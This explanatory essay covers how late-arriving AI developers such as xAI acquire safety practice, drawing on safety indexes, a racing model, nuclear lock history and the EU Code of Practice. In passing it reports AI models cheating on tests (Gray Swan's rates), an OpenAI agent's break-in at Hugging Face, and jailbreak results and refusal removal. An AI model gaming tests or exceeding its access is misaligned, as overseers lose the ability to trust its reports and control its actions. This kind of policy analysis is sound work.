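xAI is the only company in both editions whose score fell. It went from a D to an F, and from fourth place to seventh since the winter edition. The experts found useful threat modelling in its framework, but no one with clear authority to stop a release and no body to check the company's work, so they considered its thresholds effectively non-binding. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In the area of current harms, they gave xAI an F and cited the sexualised images.

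The index relies mostly on what companies publish, and the Institute admits that it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey. The indicators also changed between editions, with new ones for serious incidents and military use, and these changes may explain part of the fall. The evidence predates the model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

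All three companies with an F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) began in 2023. A lack of time to build up safety practice may not fully explain their grades, since xAI's score went down as it got older.

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, and other models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave instead of reviewing documents. The team, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested five language models on the same public benchmarks for safety, established jailbreaks, and questions based on rules such as the EU's AI Act. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour.

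| Model | Developer | Benchmarks | Jailbreaks | Compliance with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 91.59% | 54.26% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 88.06% | 41.17% | 73.54% |
| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | 82.09% | 31.43% | 64.58% |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 80.19% | 33.42% | 77.11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 66.60% | 46.39% | 45.97% |

Ma and colleagues write that Grok ranks last or near-last throughout. Its benchmark and compliance results fit that description, but under jailbreaks it came second, ahead of Gemini. The figure they give for Grok in their 18-language test is probably a mistake, because it is identical to Grok's compliance score and contradicts their own ranking.

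Grok 4.1 Fast is a faster, cheaper model than xAI's best, which may put it at a disadvantage. Its weak score on ordinary benchmarks still matters, because those benchmarks are public and developers can train for them. Alibaba and ByteDance also came after the leading US companies, but their models did much better, so arriving late can't fully explain xAI's result.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic shows that a company can start late and be stricter about safety than an earlier developer. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on safety there, founded it in 2021. It published its safety framework in September 2023, three months before OpenAI first released its own, and it leads the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking.

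Both Anthropic and xAI hired from earlier laboratories, so hiring experienced staff isn't enough by itself to transfer safety learning. Anthropic's founders included people who had made safety their work and left OpenAI partly to do more of it. Most of xAI's founders were known for building models. People bring their priorities as well as their knowledge, which makes Anthropic a poor test of either alone. Its example does suggest that a late-comer can acquire much of an earlier developer's safety learning by hiring the right people and giving them authority.

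The records of older developers suggest that an early start doesn't guarantee good safety practice. Google was doing leading AI research long before xAI existed, but it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro well after unveiling the model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weak models in FAR.AI's test, though Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the test isn't a full assessment of Gemini's safety. Gray Swan recorded a cheating rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, even higher than Grok 4.7's, but only 8.0% for the later Gemini 4 Neon.

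So xAI isn't uniquely careless, and experience doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. However, Google had published some documentation for most of its strongest models, while xAI had published none for Grok 4 or its predecessors by July 2025. Google knows how to defend a model well, so its weak result in FAR.AI's test is further evidence that priorities matter.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes how such priorities can arise even among people who take the danger seriously. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Team $i$ has a capability $c_i$ and chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i - s_i$ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

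A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s_L$, the follower can win only with a safety level below $s_L - \Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of just under $s_L - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s_L(1-e)$. It therefore gains by cutting its own safety and overtaking when

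$$s_L - \Delta > s_L(1-e) \quad\text{or}\quad s_L > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. If the leader chose perfect safety, the follower would have a reason to overtake it, since the follower could win at almost 0.8 safety rather than accept a payoff of 0.5. In the safest outcome that neither team would want to change, the leader lowers its safety to 0.4 and the follower to 0.2. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. Perfect safety is stable only if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

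Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase it, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to cut corners.

In this model, every team knows enough to choose perfect safety, which makes it a reasonable starting point for xAI. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, yet he runs a company with weaker safeguards than its main rivals. The model can explain this without assuming that he is insincere, since a team that fears disaster will still take risks if it dislikes the thought of a rival winning. This enmity may well be high for xAI, as Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it.

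Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarises the index's finding that the largest companies have weakened important commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted their promises to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A leader in the model behaves similarly when a less careful follower comes close. But the companies are also racing one another, so it would be wrong to blame xAI in particular.

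The model fits other parts of the record badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, while AI companies release new AI models every few months and can improve their safeguards between releases, as xAI did with its documentation. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, whereas xAI's light safeguards are partly a way to attract customers. It doesn't explain why a company would withhold test results it already had. Lateness also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose stricter rules than OpenAI, unless Anthropic cared less about who won or expected customers to pay for safety.

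If the model is roughly right about incentives, a company loses less by being careful when its rivals have to be careful too. The White House accord that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed in September 2026 might help bring this about. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should set up internal controls and a team to oversee them, let outsiders assess them, and report the results to a committee of its board. xAI would gain the outside checks that the index's reviewers found missing. But the accord is voluntary, and xAI had already signed voluntary commitments in Seoul before it released Grok 4 without a model card.

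## How nuclear safety technology passed to later nuclear states

xAI could hire people who had already built safety systems elsewhere. Most states that built nuclear weapons after the United States couldn't hire its weapons designers, so their history shows more clearly how much a late-comer can learn from documents. The United States also had to decide several times whether to help another nuclear state, sometimes a hostile one, keep its weapons under control.

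### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that documents were never enough to build a bomb. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting each other. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

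In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, MacKenzie explains how history can test whether tacit knowledge matters. If documents were enough, a state with the nuclear material and a detailed design could build a bomb without much trouble. If tacit knowledge matters, a team that never worked with its predecessors has to recreate much of what they knew, and its copy may differ from the original.

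The Americans themselves had underestimated the work of building an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because what had looked like simple practical tasks turned out to be hard engineering problems.

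By the late 1980s, the American laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs of up to a million lines. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the work still needed judgement, for example about which parts of a program to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew but couldn't. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues for review, so the judgement belonged largely to the group rather than to any one person.

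Many of these designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own importance. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The later programmes provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony.

| State | Work began | First test | Worked with an earlier team? | Tried to copy a design? |
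|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No sign of it |

Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists decided that copying this design was safer than using their own. Yulii Khariton, who led the work, recalled that they still had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master it.

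Britain's experience is the most informative for AI because Britain had people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They knew what the finished weapon should look like, but none had seen the whole American process for making it. In 1944 Britain planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers. A company that hires a few people from a rival's safety team may have a similar problem, since each of them knows only part of the team's work.

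The dates exaggerate how hard the design work was, because each of these states also had to produce its own nuclear material. The states also differed in funding and urgency. The first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if weapons design could only be learned by working with experienced designers. By contrast, the first three tests by the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, founded in 1952, failed or fell far short. Its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but relations between the two laboratories were poor. These failures are still weak evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, because Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying existing ones.

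Late-comers had to redo much of the work even with good documents, and they needed a large organisation to do it, but the history doesn't show that they always need personal contact. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if the designers retired without training successors. If an AI company loses its safety team, its files might preserve less of the team's practice than the company expected.

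Although the study is about making weapons work, safety also affected the British design. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb before take-off. British engineers thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, and planned to finish the assembly in flight. They then worried about an accident during in-flight assembly, and changed the design in 1950. In this respect Britain, the late-comer, was more cautious than the United States, but its caution created technical work that the American documents couldn't help with.

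### Permissive action links

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers developed PALs around 1960, largely because the United States kept weapons in allied countries in Europe, where a few guards might not have stopped someone from seizing one. President Kennedy ordered PALs for these weapons in 1962. A PAL protects against a rogue officer or a thief, but designers rely on other features to prevent a detonation in a fire or a plane crash.

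The first PALs were essentially combination locks, and an engineer could explain the principle without saying much about the weapon. Engineers built later versions more deeply into the weapon's electronics so that a thief couldn't bypass them, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. These changes made the locks more secure but harder to describe to a foreigner without revealing how the weapon works.

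In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic permissive action link (PAL) designs with the Soviet Union. It wanted Soviet weapons locked too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill Americans and start a war that neither government wanted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes this sharing to the clear benefit for both sides and the simplicity of the early locks.

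Having a lock doesn't guarantee that people will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until the 1970s, because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorised launches. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code. If Blair was right, even the country that invented these locks had them for years before it used them properly.

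### Simple and complex safety technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether a state helps a rival in this way depends partly on the technology. A general description may be enough to pass on a simple safety device, such as an early PAL. A complex device involves tacit knowledge, so experts from both countries have to work together for some time. Rivals resist this because the expert who gives advice may reveal secrets about his own country's weapons, and the one who receives it has to show a foreigner how his weapons work.

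The record of American help since the 1960s broadly fits this argument:

- France, an ally, got help in the 1970s through "negative guidance". French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.
- Russia got extensive help in the 1990s with protecting its nuclear materials. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years.
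- China reportedly asked for information about PALs in the early 1990s. The United States refused because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons.
- Pakistan received training and equipment to guard its nuclear sites after 2001, but reportedly no PALs. American lawyers objected to sharing them, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

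The technology isn't the only possible explanation. Russia was poor and fairly friendly to the United States in the 1990s, while American suspicion of China was growing. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a device's complexity from the effect of relations between two governments. The two also affect each other, since scientists who have already worked together can more easily discuss sensitive subjects.

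Such contacts can survive for some time without much official support. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as nuclear terrorism. The programme built on long-standing relationships between American and Chinese scientists. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

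China has done much better as a late-comer in civilian technology. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has "achieved a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, took part in U.S. cooperation with China on civilian nuclear science, power and safety. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he remembers China as "a latecomer in all and eager to learn" when that cooperation began.

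Earlier developers of nuclear power also had good reason to teach later ones, because an accident anywhere could turn the public against reactors everywhere. After the Chernobyl disaster, the companies that run nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send experts to review each other's plants. These reviews pass on organisational practice about as directly as an industry can, but they require companies to let competitors or foreigners watch them work, which AI companies rarely do.

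### The dispute over helping rivals

Some people object to sharing safety technology even when sharing it is technically easy. Feaver and Niou (1996) explain in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that the international rules against proliferation deny countries critical materials, so a country that defies the rules is more likely to build an unsafe arsenal. In their account, the United States must then choose whether to keep up the pressure and hope the country gives up its weapons, attack it, or help it make the weapons safer.

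Help might reward a country for breaking the rules and so encourage others to do the same. A simple calculation shows when this would outweigh the benefit. Suppose $N$ states have nuclear weapons, and each has a yearly chance $p$ of an accidental or unauthorised detonation. The expected number of detonations a year is $Np$. Help reduces each state's risk by a fraction $r$, but the prospect of getting help increases the number of nuclear states by a fraction $g$. The expected number falls only if

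$$(1+g)(1-r) < 1 \quad\text{or}\quad g < \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If help halves the risk from each nuclear state, the number of such states would have to double before the policy did more harm than good. If help reduces the risk by only a tenth, one new nuclear state for every nine existing ones would cancel the benefit. Few governments seem likely to build a bomb because they expect other states to supply the locks, so this objection is probably strongest against help that achieves little.

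The calculation leaves out deliberate use, which raises a more serious objection. Military planners want weapons that always work when a leader orders their use and never work otherwise. A state without reliable locks may keep its weapons in pieces, away from the missiles that would carry them, which makes them slow to use. With reliable locks, the state may feel safe enough to assemble the weapons and send them to the front. Help with safety could make a weapon less likely to go off by accident in storage but also make war more dangerous.

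Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gives a different reason to doubt how much such help can do. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces and found that the military often failed to learn from them. People who reported a mistake risked their careers, secrecy kept the news from spreading, and each service protected its reputation. A foreign government can supply a lock, but it can't easily change how an army treats an officer who reports a mistake. On this view, help is more useful if it includes advice on training and reporting, which again requires close contact.

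These objections are a reason to choose carefully what to share, not to refuse all help. The early PALs were a good choice because both sides benefited and the locks did not make a bomb more powerful. Help that would allow a new nuclear state to put its weapons on alert is harder to justify.

### How AI researchers use the comparison

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a rival safer. It concludes from the PAL case that experts need to know each other before their governments have something urgent to discuss. But it warns that technical help with safety could improve Chinese AI in general, and suggests that topics such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting may be safer.

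Bucknall and colleagues examine this trade-off in more detail. They ask whether cooperation would

- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere,
- help a rival catch up,
- reveal secrets, or
- give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these tests to the four areas of technical safety work in the table.

| Area | Example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
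| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Common standards for safety frameworks and incident reports | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a shared computing cluster | A partner may use the computers to build something dangerous |
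| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do in biology or cyberattacks | Methods that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it |

They think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. In verification, each side can often limit what the other sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, states flew over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations are harder because a good test of dangerous skills may contain national secrets, and it gives anyone who wants to build a model with those skills a way to measure progress. Rivals can still cooperate with little risk on tests for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers.

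These are the researchers' judgements about risks, not results from actual cooperation, and they didn't try to compare the benefits. That omission matters most for protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe to share because they mostly record what all the parties already know. For the same reason, a late-comer can't learn much from them that it couldn't have read elsewhere. It would learn more by running difficult evaluations with an earlier developer, but that kind of cooperation carries the greatest risk for governments. Ding's argument about complex nuclear technologies points to the same conflict between learning and risk.

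AI researchers have more contact with their rivals than bomb designers had. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-authors. University researchers can teach each other methods this way, but they usually know little about how a large company monitors its users or decides to delay a release.

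The worry that help with safety makes weapons more usable also applies to AI. A company with better safeguards may release a model that it would otherwise have kept private. If the safeguards then fail, helping the company build them will have made things worse.

### Differences between nuclear weapons and AI

AI developers publish far more about safety than nuclear states do, and much of what they publish already reaches late-comers such as DeepSeek without any agreement between governments. The refusal to share PALs with China therefore has no close parallel in published safety work. It is more like companies keeping some of their practices to themselves, such as how staff investigate a suspicious account.

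MacKenzie points out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, while tacit knowledge has to be passed from person to person or developed again. A late-comer can download a filter model and run it the same day, whereas a state that received a drawing of a PAL still had to manufacture the lock and fit it to its own weapons.

But capability is software too, which makes AI late-comers more dangerous than nuclear ones in one respect. A nuclear late-comer needed years of work and thousands of staff to build a bomb, which at least gave it time to develop some routines for handling one. Iraq bought much of the necessary equipment in the 1980s and still hadn't solved all the problems of building a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the results of the earlier developer's training without going through a similar process. The need for tacit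 knowledge slowed both weapons and safety practice in nuclear programs, but with open weights it mostly slows safety practice.

A PAL also works under easier conditions than the refusals in an open-weight model. The state that owns the weapon wants the lock to hold and keeps the weapon under guard, so a thief has little time to break the lock. Anyone who downloads a model has a complete copy and can work on removing its refusals for as long as they like. System-level safeguards on a company's own servers are more like PALs, because the company controls both the model and the safeguards.

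Finally, safety research can make an AI model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to give better answers. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them more useful. PALs did not make bombs more powerful, so the United States could share the early designs without strengthening Soviet weapons. An AI company that shares a technique like this with a rival may also improve the rival's product.

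When a safety method also improves the product, earlier developers are less willing to share it, but late-comers have a reason to adopt it once they know about it. DeepSeek and xAI trained their models on human preferences without a treaty requiring it, because customers prefer models trained this way. Account monitoring and the authority to delay a release don't improve a product in the same way, so a late-comer that knows how to set up both may still decide against them.

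## The EU Code of Practice and reliance on another developer's safety work

A law can require safety work that doesn't pay for itself. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can do so. The experts who drafted the code had to decide how much of this work a company may skip if someone has already done it for a similar model.

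### What signatories promise

The code is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters say they had 5 to 15 companies in mind and warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

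Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies the model's risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then explains its decision to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report.

Other developers' work can add to these duties. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art", so when an earlier developer publishes a better test, a late-comer that has signed may have to use one that is as good. A serious incident with a similar model can also oblige a signatory to revise its Model Report. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might be such an incident for companies with comparable agents. But companies report incidents to the authorities, not to each other, so a competitor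 may never hear of one that stays confidential.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The third draft of the code, which CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates to 11 March 2025, had a category of "safely derived models". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives such models as an example of a minor modification to a model that the developer has already assessed. Under the template, the developer may skip some or all of the assessment process if the reasons for accepting the original model clearly apply to the new version. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the draft, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work on derived models.

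The final chapter instead uses the term "similarly safe or safer models", which METR (2025) adopted in an updated template that August. The developer compares its model with a *safe reference model*. Its model no longer has to be derived from the reference model, which can come from another company.

A company can use a model as a safe reference for a given risk if all of these are true:

- The model was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
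- The company has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", including its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it where the company has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights.
- The company has no other good reason to think the model's risks unacceptable.

It must then compare its new model with the reference:

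- It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible error and small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

A company that is unsure, for example because it knows little about the reference model, has to leave a wide safety margin. A model that passes these tests gets the following relief.

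| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | The company's own team and independent outsiders | The company's own team |
| Access after release | Free access for outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Model Report updates | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | No fixed schedule, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
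| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The company still has to identify risks, test the model itself, maintain safeguards that withstand jailbreaks, report incidents, and justify the comparison in its Model Report. So the code exempts it from outside scrutiny far more than from safety work.

That choice is questionable because outsiders are well placed to notice when a company has wrongly judged its model to be similar. The AI Office can check the justification only if it has enough experts. In their 2025 statement, the drafters supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people.

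The chapter also doesn't make clear whether a model that benefited from the lighter rules can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could accumulate, as they can when developers defend each release by its marginal risk. Requiring every new model to match a reference that outsiders had fully evaluated would prevent this. If a reference later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to the far more dangerous GLM-5.3 in less than half that time, about ten weeks.

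### Three examples

The outcomes below are inferences from the wording of the chapter, not rulings by the Commission or a court.

Suppose a company fine-tunes its own fully assessed model to answer a bank's customers. It knows the original well, and the new version probably scores no higher on dangerous skills, so the new version should qualify. The main difficulty is that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The comparison covers only *known* differences in safeguards, so a company could benefit from not looking for them. However, the company must still separately test whether its safeguards work, and if it found that they had become much weaker, the new version would fail the comparison.

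The same company would not qualify for cyberattacks if further training made the model much better at building exploits, as happened with GLM-5.3. It might still qualify for manipulation, because the code treats each risk separately. It could then skip outside evaluation for manipulation, but would still have to provide updates every six months if the model was among the company's most capable.

A company that builds on another firm's open weights faces a different problem. Often it won't need the exemption, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes over a third of the original's training compute. If it does become the provider of a model with systemic risk, the outcome depends on which weights it chose:

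- GLM-5.3 would probably fail as a reference. It came out after July 2025, and Z.ai hasn't signed the code, so the AI Office is unlikely to have a Model Report for it.
- DeepSeek-R1 could pass the first test because of its age, without any assessment. But a company aiming for the current frontier would gain nothing from this, since its own model would have to score no higher than R1.
- An open model from a signatory that has filed a Model Report is the best candidate. The weights let the new developer run its own tests, but may not tell it what the training data contained or how the first developer filtered them. It might have to ask for that information, because the AI Office treats Model Reports as confidential.

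A company that distilled a closed model through an API fails the code's conditions most clearly. If it distilled Claude, for example, Claude could well have a complete Model Report, since Anthropic has signed the code. But the company has only Claude's answers, not the weights or other information it would need to assess Claude. Its own model also runs without Anthropic's classifiers and account checks, which is a known difference in safeguards. The company could try to use its own previous model as the reference, but it presumably distilled Claude to get a more capable model, which would fail the benchmark comparison.

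Under these rules, a developer gets the most credit for improving its own models, some for working openly with another developer, and none for copying another model's answers. This is reasonable because the distillation experiments found that a teacher model's caution often doesn't transfer to the student.

### Who signed, and what the others still owe

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, so the Chinese late-comers with the most capable open-weight models have not promised to follow the code.

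Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025), so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

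Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act but must find their own way to prove they meet them. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to get less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

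For the first time, a late-comer that ignores published safety methods may have to explain why to a regulator. If Meta offers Muse Spark Open in the EU, for example, the Commission could ask how Meta assessed the risk of releasing the weights. But the Commission's power is weakest where it would matter most, because it can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model after ordering a company to withdraw it, and it has little leverage over a developer with no business in Europe.

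### Doing less because a rival has done less

Much of the relief in the code depends on someone having made a model safe, but one exemption depends only on what other developers have released. A model is exempt from the requirements for protecting its weights against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable as a rule about theft, because a thief would gain little, but it also means that a careless open release can reduce other companies' security requirements.

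OpenAI's policy applies similar reasoning to safeguards in general. In April 2025, the company added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its requirements in the relevant area if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

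OpenAI's reason is that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can still prevent. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and a promise to stay more protective than a rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. Z.ai and Moonshot have already released models that help with exploits, and OpenAI still restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions in September 2026. That is mildly reassuring, but neither company's model was as capable as Astra, so the clause hasn't really been tested.

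Anthropic's change went further. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

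Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will be unable to do safety research on the strongest models. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood Anthropic's decision but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals would continue regardless. But every company in a close race can say the same of the others, much as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Anthropic's nearest competitors are also only slightly behind or ahead, so it may rarely have the lead that its promise requires.

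Both companies have signed the EU code, which limits these policies somewhat. Signatories may develop and release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and the chapter makes no exception for cases where a rival is careless. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards, it would still have to give the AI Office a detailed justification.

This limit is less firm than it sounds, because each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies must also consider what other available models can do, so they could still make the marginal-risk argument. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept it.

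## What the time lag between developers means for risk

Regulators and defenders have limited time to react to a dangerous new capability before a less careful developer matches it. The *lag* is the time between the first model to reach a given capability and a later developer's model that matches it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though the figure depends considerably on the measure used.

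### How far behind the late-comers are

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of the lag for cyberattacks. It gave two open-weight models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption, and allowed five attempts at each. A data analyst with little security experience could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require at least ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks, including the 32-step one that Kimi K3 faced. It then looked for the closed models with the most similar results.

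| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Simulated networks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | over 7 months |

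AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. V4 Pro's result on the networks falls outside the new range, so the evidence for a shorter lag comes mainly from GLM-5.2 and the short tasks.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the task results, because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model that stalls halfway through may lack hacking skill, or it may just be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It warns that the figures apply only to cyberattacks. They also don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump closed models made in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

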